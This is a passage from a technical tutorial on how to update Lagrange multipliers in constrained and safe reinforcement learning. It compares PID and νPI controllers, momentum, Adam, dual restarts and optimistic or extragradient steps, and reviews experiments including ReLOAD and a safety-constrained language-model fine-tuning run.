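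The update rule explains this. With K_I = 0.1, a single batch whose error is 10 raises λ from 0 to 1, and u from 0 to 0.5. A few such batches leave little weight on the reward, and a few safe ones remove the penalty again. The policy changes too slowly to follow each swing, so the average cost appears stable, but the agent learns almost nothing about earning reward from updates where u is near 1. With a steadier multiplier, it learns from the reward at every update.

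If Baelde's explanation for why the oscillations vanish is right, the oscillations should first grow as K_I increases, peak where the loop's natural frequency matches the pace of policy improvement, and then shrink.

### The derivative runs

Stooke and colleagues ran their main test of the derivative term on DoggoButton1, with a cost limit of 200. Adding the term to either plain dual ascent or the proportional-integral controller removed the overshoot, but also made the cost approach the limit more slowly.

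In two further experiments, they raised the limit after 5 million steps, from 10 to 35 on PointGoal1 and from 50 to 100 on CarButton1. The cost rose quickly past the new limit without a derivative term, but adding the term made the rise more gradual and the overshoot smaller. These results, too, appear only as curves. They also tested the derivative term much less than the proportional term, which they tested across the full sweep of K_I on all four tasks.

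## Choosing an optimiser for the multiplier

Plain dual ascent is a gradient step on λ, so any standard optimiser can replace it, which is a more familiar option than a controller. Neither momentum nor Adam looks like a good default for a multiplier, though both speed up the training of most neural networks. Positive momentum removes damping, and Adam's results vary erratically with its step size.

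Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, compared these optimisers with νPI, a proportional-integral rule they proposed. Unlike the PID rule of Stooke and colleagues, νPI has no derivative term and applies the proportional gain to a moving average of the error.

### The νPI rule

After each measurement, the program updates the average m and then the multiplier:

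m_t = νm_{t−1} + (1 − ν)e_t

λ_{t+1} = λ_0 + K_P m_t + K_I(e_0 + e_1 + … + e_t)

The coefficient ν (the Greek letter nu) sets how much of the old average remains. At ν = 0 the average is just the latest error, which gives ordinary proportional-integral control, and if the two gains are also equal, the update is an optimistic step. Subtracting the formula for λ_t gives the recursive form:

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + K_I e_t + K_P(1 − ν)(e_t − m_{t−1})

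The K_I part is plain dual ascent. The K_P part compares the latest error with the recent average, raising λ if the violation is getting worse and lowering it if it is improving. For a cost limit, the program then sets λ to zero if it is negative.

Sohrabi and colleagues suggest starting the average at the first error, so that the first update is a plain dual ascent step. In the worked run with K_P = 19, using the recursive form with ν = 0, this makes λ start at 0 instead of 19 and peak at about 4, and the cost never falls below the limit. But the violation takes 168 updates to halve, and the cumulative violation is 200 instead of 40.

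### Momentum as a negative proportional gain

Sohrabi and colleagues prove that standard momentum with coefficient β, also called Polyak momentum, is a special case of νPI, with

ν = β, K_I = α/(1 − β), K_P = −αβ/(1 − β)²

and an initial average of (1 − β)e_0. Nesterov momentum, which adds a look-ahead to each step, has the same ν and K_I but K_P = −αβ²/(1 − β)². For positive β, both proportional gains are negative.

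The minus sign arises because each error is added to λ gradually. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.9, an error of 1 adds 0.01 to λ immediately, 0.009 at the next update, 0.0081 after that, and 0.1 in total. λ therefore equals an integral term with a gain of 0.1, minus the amount that past errors have yet to add, which is proportional to the moving average of the errors. When the violation shrinks, this subtracted amount shrinks too, which gives λ an extra push upwards just as the policy is improving.

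These settings have the same K_I as the worked run, but K_P is −0.9, which cancels nine tenths of the task's own damping. In the linear model, the swings take about 160,000 updates to halve instead of 1,540. If the user adds the momentum without reducing α from 0.1, K_I becomes 1 and K_P becomes −9, and the swings double about every 180 updates until λ hits zero.

Negative Polyak momentum, which helps in some games, produces a small positive K_P. The ratio of K_P to K_I is −β/(1 − β), which stays below one half for any β above −1, whereas critical damping in the worked run requires a ratio of 190. Nesterov momentum can't produce a positive K_P because β² is never negative.

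Positive momentum helps if the algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy for each λ before updating λ again, because the multiplier updates then minimize a fixed function. *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* (2021) shows that entropy makes this function smooth, and applies Nesterov's method, whose error after T steps is at most of order 1/T² if the gradients are exact. *Faster Algorithm and Sharper Analysis for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2021) adds a quadratic penalty on λ and obtains a better convergence rate with acceleration than with plain gradient steps. These results don't apply to PPO, which changes the policy only a little between multiplier updates. As *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out, the objective is linear in λ when the policy is fixed, so it has no curvature for momentum to exploit.

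### Faster, slower or in the opposite direction

The recursive form shows when νPI differs from plain dual ascent. Let ψ = K_P(1 − ν) / (K_I + K_P(1 − ν)), and suppose the average error has been positive.

- If the latest error is above the average, νPI raises λ faster than plain dual ascent.
- If it lies between ψ times the average and the average itself, νPI raises λ more slowly.
- If it is positive but below ψ times the average, νPI lowers λ while plain dual ascent still raises it.
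- If it is negative, both lower λ, and νPI does so faster.

The next table gives an example of each for the drone, with a limit of 25 late steps and an average error of 10. νPI uses K_I = 0.02, K_P = 0.04 and ν = 0.5, so ψ is also 0.5. The last column uses Polyak momentum with β = 0.5 and α = 0.01, which give the same K_I.

| Measured cost | Error | Plain dual ascent | νPI | Positive momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
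| 40 | 15 | +0.30 | +0.40 | +0.25 |
| 33 | 8 | +0.16 | +0.12 | +0.18 |
| 28 | 3 | +0.06 | −0.08 | +0.13 |
| 21 | −4 | −0.08 | −0.36 | +0.06 |

Momentum reacts too weakly when the violation grows and too strongly when it shrinks. In the last row, momentum raises the penalty on a policy that already meets the limit.

### Support vector machine

Sohrabi and colleagues began with a problem whose correct multipliers are known. A hard-margin support vector machine separates two groups of points with the widest possible gap, and each training point adds one constraint. They trained on 70 of 100 iris flowers from two species, so there were 70 multipliers to learn. They kept the model's own optimiser the same and, for each multiplier optimiser, searched for the settings that came closest to the correct multipliers after 5,000 steps.

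Every method that didn't diverge classified all the flowers correctly, but only νPI reached the correct multipliers. Plain dual ascent, Adam and both kinds of momentum kept oscillating or stayed far from the solution. νPI needed a K_P of at least 1 to converge, and larger values let it converge over a wider range of K_I. The filter was a disadvantage here, where the constraints had no noise. Convergence was most common at ν = 0, and no combination of gains converged at ν = 0.9.

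### Sparsity

The second experiment limited how many parts of a ResNet-18 image classifier could remain active. The researchers trained the network, which has about 11 million parameters, on CIFAR-10 images for 200 epochs. In one version, each of eight layers had its own limit and multiplier. Accuracy tends to rise with the number of active parts, so a layer far below its limit wastes capacity, much like an over-conservative policy.

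All methods used a multiplier step size that earlier work had tuned for plain dual ascent. The table shows averages over five runs with a limit of 70%. Violations are in percentage points, and a negative value means the result was below the limit.

| Multiplier rule | Lowest layer | Highest layer | Range | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dual ascent | −27.8 | −5.2 | 22.0 | 92.0% | 84.1% |
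| Momentum, β = 0.3 | −26.3 | −2.3 | 24.0 | 91.9% | 82.5% |
| Momentum, β = −0.5 | −26.5 | −7.9 | 18.9 | 91.9% | 83.6% |
| Dual restarts | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 95.0% | 85.3% |
| νPI, K_P = 8 | −1.7 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 95.1% | 86.2% |

The paper's main text labels these figures as results for a 30% limit, but its appendix lists them under 70%. For 30%, the appendix gives ranges of 8.5 for plain dual ascent and 0.6 for νPI. At a 10% limit, νPI's range was only slightly smaller, at 3.2 against 3.9 for plain dual ascent. Its training accuracy was still ten points higher than plain dual ascent's, which emptied at least one layer.

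With a single limit of 30% for the whole network, plain dual ascent ended 13.9 points below the limit. Runs with momentum coefficients from −0.9 to 0.9 all ended between 13 and 18 points below it, and β = 0.9 was the worst for both kinds of momentum. νPI came within 0.2 points of the limit with K_P = 14.4, which is about 18,000 times its K_I and far beyond what negative momentum can supply. Smaller values of K_P left more overshoot, while a K_P of 24 damped the multiplier so heavily that the network was still 5.7 points above the limit when training stopped.

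νPI was also the only rule in this test that ended with a multiplier above zero. When the researchers trained new networks with λ fixed at νPI's final values, the networks came very close to the intended density. With λ fixed at plain dual ascent's final value of zero, every part stayed active.

Adam is awkward for a multiplier because it includes positive momentum and because its rescaling hides the size of the violation. A steady violation of 15 moves λ about as far as a steady violation of 0.15. With a single limit of 50%, Adam gave these results:

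| Adam step size | Violation | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 2.0 | 98.5% |
| 0.00008 | −7.3 | 98.0% |
| 0.001 | −0.1 | 97.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.0 | 95.3% |
| 0.08 | 0.0 | 90.5% |

Adam can hit the limit almost exactly, but accuracy keeps falling as the step size grows. νPI ended within 0.2 points of the same limit with 98% accuracy. With a 30% limit, the best Adam run was 0.7 points below the limit, and the run with the largest step size overshot by 5.5 points.

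### Fairness

The third task was to classify people in a census dataset while giving ten groups, defined by race and sex, the same rate of positive predictions. The researchers updated the multipliers once per epoch, using the exact rates over the whole training set. The remaining noise therefore came from the classifier, which kept changing as it trained on small random batches.

Without filtering, the proportional term amplified this noise and training became unstable. The best setting was ν = 0.99 with K_P = 5 and K_I = 0.03. This filter cuts λ's immediate response to a change in the error from 5 times the change to 0.05 times. Filtered νPI reached a training accuracy of 92.4%, against 89% for plain dual ascent, and its multipliers settled sooner. The largest final violation was about 1.7% in every constrained run, compared with 20% without constraints, so νPI's benefit was faster settling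 and higher accuracy.

### Dual restarts

Dual restarts, which did well in the sparsity test, are a simpler remedy for overshoot. As soon as the measured cost falls below the limit, the program resets λ to zero. Zero is the multiplier's best response to the current policy, and the reset discards the accumulated error that would otherwise push the cost further down.

But a constraint that binds at the solution needs a positive λ, and each restart resets it to zero. In the worked run, a restart at update 162 would prevent the cost from falling to 0.87 below the limit. The cost would then rise to a peak of 0.09 above the limit before λ had regrown enough to bring it down. The next restart would come about 315 updates after the first, and the cycle would repeat indefinitely, with an average violation of about 0.06. This is consistent with the sparsity results, where restarts usually ended slightly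 above the limit.

Restarts are even less suitable for reinforcement learning because the cost estimates are noisy. When the true cost is at the limit, every batch whose estimated cost falls below the limit by chance would remove the whole penalty. Sohrabi and colleagues also saw restarts fail in the support vector machine task, where some constraints hold with equality at the solution.

### Tests in reinforcement learning

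None of these three experiments involved reinforcement learning. Their constraint values were exact or nearly so, whereas an agent estimates its cost from a limited number of episodes and changes which states it visits. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien extended the theory in 2025, but their experiments used small synthetic problems.

A closer test comes from Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PPO-EAL*, who train robots with PPO, a quadratic penalty and this multiplier rule:

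new λ = max(0, λ + α × error + k × (cost − previous cost))

They call the last term momentum, but it is νPI's proportional term with ν = 0 and K_P = k, and it has the opposite effect to positive Polyak momentum. They trained a simulated four-legged robot with and without this term, using five random seeds. One constraint allowed excessive joint torque in at most 5 of every 100,000 steps. The average was 8.4 without the term and 4.2 with it, while the reward rose slightly, from 27.4 to 27.5. However, two of the five runs with the term still clearly broke a limit, compared with three without it.

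In a further test with six combinations of limits, one run met all its limits without the proportional term and three did with it. Every run also had the quadratic penalty, which adds damping too, so the experiment measures only the proportional term's additional effect. It didn't test Adam, Polyak momentum or a filtered error, so the best multiplier optimiser for reinforcement learning is still an open question.

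*Structural Dual Adaptation* avoids the choice by computing λ from scratch for each batch. It minimizes a function of λ alone by ternary search, which repeatedly discards a third of the remaining interval, so the multiplier needs no step size. Between zero and a cap, the result is

λ = w × (average cost + weighted cost − d)

where w sets the strength and the weighted cost favors episodes with a high return after the penalty. The penalty can start before the average cost reaches the limit, because two cost terms count against a single limit. This rule has no accumulated error to work off, but it also lacks the integral term that would bring the cost exactly to the limit. The paper proves an exact match only for a value of w that depends on the unknown λ⋆.

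### Choosing the gains

Sohrabi and colleagues suggest first setting K_P high enough to have a clear effect, then trying several values of K_I around a step size that works for plain dual ascent. They recommend ν = 0 if the constraint measurements have no noise. In their sparsity task, increasing K_P nearly always reduced overshoot, so a user could find a good value by bisection.

Starting high is riskier in reinforcement learning. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a benchmark for safe agents, warns that too large a K_P makes λ oscillate and worsens performance. Ding and colleagues instead tune both step sizes first, then add the proportional term. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien suggest changing the gain during training, using existing schedules from penalty methods. One such schedule raises the gain whenever the violation isn't shrinking fast enough.

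Measurement noise limits how large K_P should be on the first attempt. A measurement error of s moves λ by about K_P(1 − ν)s through the proportional term. With the earlier standard error of 3.7 late steps, K_P = 0.5 makes λ jump by about 1.9 without a filter and by 0.19 with ν = 0.9. If λ is around 2, only the filtered version is usable. The filter's averaging window should also be short compared with the oscillation period, because a slow filter delays the damping. At ν = 0.9 the window mostly covers the last ten or so updates, which is short enough if the period is several hundred updates but too long if it is twenty.

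## Taking optimistic and extragradient steps

Optimistic and extragradient steps are two standard ways to make the players in a game converge to a saddle point. Both replace the gradient at the current point with an estimate of the gradient at the point the players are about to reach. They don't change the solution, because they need no entropy bonus or extra penalty.

### The two updates on the product game

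A plain step with step size η moves a player by η times its present slope, g_t. An optimistic step uses 2g_t − g_{t−1}, which is the present slope plus its latest change. In the product game, where one player minimizes xy over x and the other maximizes it over y, the updates are

new x = x − η(2y − previous y)

new y = y + η(2x − previous x)

An extragradient step first makes a plain trial move:

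trial x = x − ηy

trial y = y + ηx

Both players then return to where they were and move again, using the slopes found at the trial point:

new x = x − η(trial y) = (1 − η²)x − ηy

new y = y + η(trial x) = (1 − η²)y + ηx

With step size η, plain simultaneous steps have eigenvalues 1 ± iη, whose magnitude is always above 1. The extragradient eigenvalues are 1 − η² ± iη, and their squared magnitude, 1 − η² + η⁴, is below 1 for any η below 1. For the optimistic step, the largest eigenvalues have a squared magnitude of (1 + √(1 − 4η²))/2 when η is at most 1/2, which is also below 1. The optimistic method converges for step sizes up to 1/√3, or about 0.58.

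The table uses η = 0.5 and the same starting point as the earlier comparison of simultaneous and alternating steps. The first optimistic step is a plain step because there is no earlier slope to use.

| Step | Plain: distance | Optimistic: x, y | Distance | Extragradient: x, y | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.12 | 1, 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.75, 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.5, 1 | 1.12 | 0.31, 0.75 | 0.81 |
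| 3 | 1.40 | −0.25, 1 | 1.03 | −0.14, 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 1.56 | −0.75, 0.5 | 0.90 | −0.46, 0.47 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 2.44 | 0.31, −0.25 | 0.40 | −0.00, −0.44 | 0.44 |

Plain steps leave the circle along its tangent. The direction of motion turns inward further along the circle, so a step taken in that later direction lands closer to the centre. The proximal point method applies this idea fully by using the slope at the exact point where the step ends. It shrinks the distance to the centre by a factor of √(1 + η²) per step, the same factor by which plain steps enlarge it, but each step requires solving an equation. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (2026) describes how earlier work came to treat the optimistic and extragradient methods as approximations of the proximal point method that need less computation. On the product game, both match it up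 to terms in η².

When steps are small, the iterates spiral inward slowly. At η = 0.01, a full turn reduces the distance to the solution by only 3%, as much as plain gradient steps would increase it.

### An optimistic multiplier is a proportional-integral rule

Applied to the multiplier alone, with e_t again the measured cost minus the limit, the optimistic step is

new λ = max(0, λ + α(2e_t − e_{t−1})) = max(0, λ + αe_t + α(e_t − e_{t−1}))

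The first α-term is plain dual ascent. The second sums over time to α times the latest error, which is a proportional term. The rule is therefore proportional-integral control with K_P = K_I = α, the special case of νPI mentioned earlier. The generalized optimistic step gives the second term its own coefficient, ω, which serves as K_P.

Two results seem to conflict on whether this is enough. Moskovitz and colleagues prove that one optimistic player and one plain player do not converge on the product game. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that an optimistic multiplier with a plain policy step converges for any positive ω on a class of problems that includes the product game, if the step sizes are small enough.

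Moskovitz and colleagues update both players at once, whereas Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien update λ first and use the new value in the policy step. With simultaneous updates and equal gains, the distance grows by a factor of about 1 + η⁴/2 per step, so at η = 0.1 it takes some 13,900 steps to double, compared with 139 when both players take plain gradient steps. On the same game, updating λ first halves the distance about every 138 steps. Simultaneous steps can do equally well if ω is twice α, since equal gains are the borderline case.

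Making the policy step optimistic too has much the same effect as raising ω. Suppose the critics have barely changed since the last update. The optimistic policy step then uses

2(A_R − λ_t A_C) − (A_R − λ_{t−1} A_C) = A_R − (2λ_t − λ_{t−1})A_C

The policy responds to a multiplier extrapolated one update ahead. In the drone example, λ rose from 1.9 to 2.2, so the optimistic policy step would use 2.5. Hovering would score 2.30, the charger 1.95 and the busy spot 1.70, so the drone would start avoiding the busy spot more strongly one batch sooner. If the policy has changed enough to alter the advantages, the optimistic step also extrapolates that change, which no multiplier rule can do.

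Neither version adds much damping at ordinary step sizes. In the worked run, the swings halve in 1,540 updates with plain steps, about 1,390 with an optimistic multiplier, and about 1,260 with two optimistic players. Critical damping would require a proportional gain of 190 times α. For small steps, two optimistic players add a damping ratio equal to half the angle, in radians, through which the loop turns per update. This is 0.005 in the worked run and about 0.16 for a loop that completes a cycle in twenty updates. The standard optimistic step therefore helps mainly where plain steps would circle forever or where the cycle is short. In other cases, the user needs an ω well above α.

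### ReLOAD

Moskovitz and colleagues built the full two-player version into reinforcement learning under the name ReLOAD, for Reinforcement Learning with Optimistic Ascent-Descent. In its simplest form, the program stores one probability for every action in every state. Let Q_t be the combined action value at update t, meaning the expected return after taking an action minus λ times the expected cost. One iteration has three steps:

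1. Evaluate the current policy to get Q_t for every state and action, and the policy's cost.
2. Multiply each action's probability by the exponential of η(2Q_t − Q_{t−1}), then rescale the probabilities in each state so that they sum to 1.
3. Add α times (2 × cost − previous cost − d) to λ, and replace a negative result with zero.

The convergence theorem covers a different form of the algorithm, which updates the visit frequencies directly and projects them back onto the set that some policy can achieve. The Lagrangian is bilinear in the visit frequencies and the multipliers, and the last iterate converges to a saddle point for any fixed step size below 1/2. This bound assumes that the gradient changes by no more than the variables do. In general the bound is 1/(2L), where L is the largest ratio of the change in the gradient to the change in the variables, so counting each collision as 10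 instead of 1 can cut the permitted step size tenfold.

The proof also assumes exact gradients. It gives no convergence rate for the constrained problem, because the paper's separate rate theorem requires curvature that a bilinear Lagrangian lacks. There is no guarantee for the three-step version above or for neural networks, since the problem is no longer convex in the policy. Moskovitz and colleagues call this the main gap in their analysis.

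When using neural networks, ReLOAD keeps a copy of the previous value network and evaluates both the old and current networks on the current batch. Simply subtracting a stored gradient would not work, because that gradient came from a different batch, and the difference would mix the change in slope with a change in which states the agent happened to visit. ReLOAD also needs a trust region, which limits how far one update may move the policy.

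A two-state problem shows why both parts matter. One action gives a reward of 1 and a constraint cost of 1, the other gives neither, and the agent may choose the first at most half the time. With neural networks, ReLOAD approached the saddle point, while the plain method circled it. Without the trust region, ReLOAD failed to converge. Subtracting the stored gradient worked nearly as well here because any two batches from two states are similar, but it did much worse on larger tasks. The final distance from the saddle point also grew sharply with the error in the value estimates.

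In the game Catch, the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball, and each step it spends in the three leftmost columns adds 0.2 to a total that should not exceed 1. The plain agent alternated between lingering on the left, which broke the limit, and ignoring balls that fell there. The ReLOAD agent waited on the right until the last moment, then caught the ball and stayed within the limit.

### Rewards and violations on the control tasks

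For a harder test, Moskovitz and colleagues looked for simulated robot tasks and limits that made ordinary agents oscillate. The table gives rewards and violations averaged over eight random seeds. "Plain" is plain dual ascent, and "PID" is the controller of Stooke and colleagues, with the proportional gain (0.95) and derivative gain (0.9) from their paper.

| Robot and limited quantity | Plain: reward | Plain: violation | PID: reward | PID: violation | ReLOAD: reward | ReLOAD: violation |
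|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, height | 361 | 6 | 463 | 49 | 592 | 39 |
| Reacher, speed | 450 | 117 | 440 | 98 | 962 | 210 |
| Walker, speed | 441 | 151 | 544 | 150 | 569 | 153 |
| Quadruped, joint torque | 567 | 558 | 655 | 603 | 768 | 615 |
| Humanoid, height | 686 | 577 | 538 | 484 | 650 | 521 |

ReLOAD's training curves oscillated much less than the plain agent's. On the height-limited walker, it found a kneeling walk, a compromise that the plain agent missed. But its average constraint violation was lower than the plain agent's only on the humanoid. It was clearly higher on three of the other tasks and about equal on the speed-limited walker.

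The paper ranks the agents by a weighted reward, which is the task reward minus the violation times an estimate of λ⋆. By this measure ReLOAD came first on all five tasks, although its lead on the humanoid was smaller than the standard error. The weight on the violation can be very small. On Reacher it was about 0.11, so a violation of 210 took only 24 points off a reward of 962. A team that treats the limit as a safety requirement would give the violation more weight.

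The experiment also included agents trained from the start with λ fixed at its estimated correct value. Their average violation was 154 on the height-limited walker, and they earned no reward on the humanoid. As in the two-lever example, knowing λ⋆ was not enough to find the right policy.

On an existing benchmark, the Real-World RL Suite, the results depended on how strict the constraint was. In the strictest walker setting, ReLOAD's violation was 157, against 428 for MetaL, a method that learns the multiplier's step size. A third agent with a learned multiplier had a violation of 17, but its reward was 313, compared with 784 for ReLOAD. In the three most lenient walker settings, ReLOAD still had violations of 15 to 20, while the others stayed below 2. The agents also used different underlying learning algorithms, so the differences may not be due to the multiplier rule. Moskovitz and colleagues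 point out that this benchmark uses extreme limits, which rarely cause oscillation. If the limit is near the lowest possible cost, for instance, little would push λ down.

### What regularization costs

In their 2023 work on last-iterate convergence, Ding and colleagues analyse a regularized method and an optimistic one. Both methods update the policy directly rather than its visit frequencies, and both use the same step size for the policy and the multiplier.

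The regularized method uses the entropy bonus and the quadratic penalty on λ described earlier, both with strength τ. The penalty removes a fraction ητ of λ at every update, so λ can only stay constant if the violation makes up the loss:

J_C − d = τλ

In the two-lever problem, this bias raises the costly lever's share from the correct 30% to about 38% when τ = 0.08, and to 31% when τ = 0.01.

A smaller τ means less bias but slower convergence. Ding and colleagues prove that the squared distance to the regularized solution shrinks by a factor of about e^(−ητ) per update, down to a remainder proportional to η/τ. To bring the final error below ε, they set τ in proportion to ε² and η in proportion to ε⁴. The number of updates then grows as 1/ε⁶, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about 64 times as many updates. The later analysis by Lu and colleagues has a factor of eleven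 instead of 64, but it requires starting from a policy already trained for the first multiplier.

The regularized result assumes exact action values and Slater's condition, which requires that some policy satisfy the constraint strictly. The method also keeps every action's probability above a small positive minimum, because the entropy term's gradient would otherwise be unbounded. Ding and colleagues write that the result doesn't require the agent to start in every state with positive probability, but Lu and colleagues list it among the results that do require this.

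An extension covers policies that score actions with a linear function of given features. It requires the approximation error to be of order ε⁸, where ε is the final error. For ε = 0.1, that is roughly 10⁻⁸, which a trained network is unlikely to reach.

### Linear convergence with optimistic policy steps

The optimistic method keeps a base policy and a base multiplier. Each iteration takes a trial step from this pair using the gradients computed at the previous trial point. It then computes the gradients at the new trial point and uses them to update the base pair. This is an extragradient step that reuses old gradients for the trial step, so each iteration needs only one new gradient evaluation.

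There is no regularization, hence no bias. Ding and colleagues prove that the distance to the set of solutions shrinks by at least a fixed factor per update. This is called linear convergence, and it means that each further halving of the error bound takes the same number of updates. The assumptions are much stronger than those for ReLOAD's visit-frequency version:

| Assumption | What happens without it |
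|---|---|
| Some policy meets the constraint with room ξ to spare | The bound on λ⋆ is proportional to 1/ξ, so nothing limits λ⋆ as ξ goes to zero |
| The agent can start in every state | The permitted step size can shrink to zero |
| All optimal policies visit each state equally often | The proof loses the weights with which it averages policy errors over states |
| The program stores a separate probability for every action in every state | The theorem doesn't apply, which rules out neural networks |
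| Action values and costs are exact | Sampling errors enter every step, and the proof has no term for them |

The second assumption fails for any robot that always starts at its charger. When an assumption fails, the guarantee no longer applies, but the method may still converge.

The guaranteed speed can also be extremely low. The step size must stay below (1 − γ)³/(4 × number of actions), among other bounds. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and four actions, this bound is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The proven improvement per update shrinks with the square of the step size, and Lu and colleagues note that the rate depends on constants that may be unbounded.

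In Ding and colleagues' small numerical experiments, the optimistic method converged without oscillation at much larger step sizes of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and fastest at 0.2. At 0.1, it reached the highest reward of the four methods compared. The regularized method oscillated at first and settled at a slightly lower reward, as expected from its bias. Natural policy gradient with a plain multiplier kept oscillating and ended up violating the constraint. The PID controller hardly oscillated but settled far below the best reward.

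Both of Ding and colleagues' methods are guaranteed to keep the violation at or below ε. To get zero violation from the final policy, the researchers train against a slightly stricter limit. They prove that a suitable margin exists when ε is small enough.

### Optimistic steps for language models

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) applies the idea to training language models on human preferences. The language model is the policy, a prompt is the state and a whole response is the action. One learned model scores helpfulness, another scores safety, and the average safety score must reach a threshold. The objective also subtracts β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's response probabilities have moved from those of a reference model.

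The KL term curves the objective much as entropy does, so each λ has one best policy. Li and colleagues prove linear convergence of the last iterate for an optimistic method whose policy can assign any probability to any response. The proof assumes Slater's condition, bounded scores, and a reference model that gives every response some minimum probability. It also assumes each policy update solves its maximization exactly.

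For a model with trainable parameters, the result is weaker. It assumes that the average update error is bounded and that response probabilities change smoothly with the parameters, and it guarantees only that the final policy reaches a neighborhood of the solution. If each update multiplies the distance to the solution by ρ, the bound multiplies the error term of a single update by up to 2/(1 − ρ), which is 200 for ρ = 0.99.

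In their toy example, the two-lever problem with β = 0.05, a reference policy at the solution, and step sizes of 0.6, the optimistic method converged and the plain one didn't. If both players move at once, a linear approximation explains the failure. The determinant of the step matrix is 1.046, so the curvature from the KL term is too weak to stop the outward spiral. With alternating steps, the determinant would be 0.97 and the plain method's swings would slowly die out. The example therefore shows an advantage over simultaneous steps, but not necessarily over the alternating steps often used in constrained training.

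In the larger experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with seven billion parameters on about 27,000 prompts. They used ordinary PPO for the policy and made only the multiplier optimistic, applying 2g_t − g_{t−1} to the logarithm of λ. They chose large step sizes, 0.00005 for the policy and 0.5 for the multiplier, to make the plain method unstable. The optimistic run ended within the safety constraint with a competitive reward, while safety deteriorated in the plain run. On test prompts, the optimistic model also scored higher on helpfulness and safety, as measured by the same kind of learned models that had guided training.

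This supports an equal-gain proportional term on log λ, which is not the algorithm in the theorems. The paper plots the results but doesn't tabulate the violations, and the comparison doesn't show whether a smaller step size would have fixed the plain method.

### Adding the step to PPO-Lagrangian

The multiplier half of the optimistic update takes one line of code and one stored number, the error from the last batch. It adds ω times the change in error since that batch to the plain dual ascent step, as in the *PPO-EAL* robot experiments. The first update is plain dual ascent. The program should update λ before the policy.

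The policy half takes more work:

1. Before training the reward and cost critics on a new batch, save a copy of each, along with the old policy and the old λ.
2. On the next batch, compute the combined advantages twice, once with the current critics and λ and once with the saved ones.
3. Give PPO twice the current advantage minus the old one.

The new batch comes from the current policy, so the old advantages describe a policy that didn't collect the data. In one of their deep-learning agents, Moskovitz and colleagues correct for this by weighting each action by how likely the old policy was to choose it. They combined ReLOAD with four learning algorithms, none of them PPO. PPO also makes many policy steps per batch, and the convergence result for an optimistic multiplier covers only one step.

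An optimistic step adds little computation because the agent collects no additional episodes. An extragradient step requires far more work in reinforcement learning because its second slope belongs to the trial policy, so the agent has to run that policy and collect another batch. With the same amount of Safety Gym data, Stooke and colleagues could have made only about 1,500 extragradient updates instead of about 3,000 ordinary ones. The extra data brings little theoretical benefit. *Accelerated and Stable Convergence with Anchored Generalized Optimistic Method* (2026) lists the same last-iterate rate for both methods on smooth convex-concave games, with the squared length of the gradient falling in proportion to one over the number of updates.

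Noise limits both methods. Suppose each slope in the product game has an independent error with standard deviation σ. With small optimistic steps, x and y end up scattered around the solution with a standard deviation of about σ each, whatever the step size, because smaller steps add less noise but weaken the inward pull by the same amount. The same holds for extragradient steps. Larger batches help, as does damping from curvature or a separate proportional gain, because that damping weakens more slowly than the inward pull as the steps shrink.

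If the noise grows with the distance from the solution, it can overpower the inward pull at any step size. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Loop Stochastic Methods for Constrained Convex-Concave Minimax Problems* (2026) notes that both methods can diverge even on simple bilinear problems when gradients are noisy. For an accelerated extragradient method, errors may accumulate unless the noise variance falls in inverse proportion to the length of the run. A run with twice as many updates would then need batches twice as large, and so four times as many episodes in total.

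There is still no good measurement of how much optimism reduces violations while a deep agent trains. Neither the ReLOAD experiments nor the language-model experiment reports cumulative violation, and a curve that oscillates less can still lie above the limit. The one-line multiplier rule with a tuned ω is the better first attempt for a team that wants fewer violations during training. The optimistic policy update is worth adding if individual runs, not averages over seeds, still switch between two extreme behaviors.

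## Preventing windup with clipping, anti-windup and smoothing

Damping makes swings die out faster, but it doesn't limit how much error the integral term stores before the policy responds. After a long violation, λ can be so far above its correct value that training takes thousands of updates to bring it back down. This is called windup, and control engineers first encountered it in machines with physical limits. When a valve is fully open, for example, the controller's integral term keeps growing as long as the error lasts, even though the valve can't open further. Lawrence, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem*, note that this can destabilize the whole control loop. *Constraint-Aware Discrete-Time PID Gain Optimization for Robotic Joint Control Under Actuator Saturation* (2026) describes windup as routine in robotics.

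Dividing the objective by 1 + λ limits the multiplier's effect, much as a valve's range limits a controller's, because the policy step hardly changes once λ is large.

### How windup builds up and unwinds

In a much stricter version of the drone example, the limit is 2 late steps per episode, and training uses plain dual ascent with α = 0.02 and λ starting at zero. If the untrained policy averages 27 late steps per episode for 200 updates, its average violation is 25.

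1. Each update adds 0.02 × 25 = 0.5 to λ. After 38 updates λ is 19, and the cost already has 95% of the weight.
2. The violation lasts another 162 updates, which take λ to 100. The cost's weight rises only to 99%, so the extra 81 does little to speed up the correction.
3. The drone now stays on its charger and has no late steps. The cost is 2 below the limit, so each update lowers λ by 0.04.
4. At that rate, λ takes 2,500 updates to return to zero.

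For the first 2,025 of those updates, the reward has less than 5% of the weight. With Bista's advantages, the charger remains the best action for 2,425 updates, until λ drops below 3. The policy is over-conservative throughout and collects almost no reward. By then, a neural network policy may give other actions almost no probability, so the return can stay low even after λ has come back down.

The recovery time is the violation times its duration, divided by the margin below the limit: 25 × 200 / 2 = 2,500. The step size α cancels out, so for the same sequence of costs, a smaller α lowers the peak of λ but does not shorten the recovery.

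### Why tight limits make recovery slow

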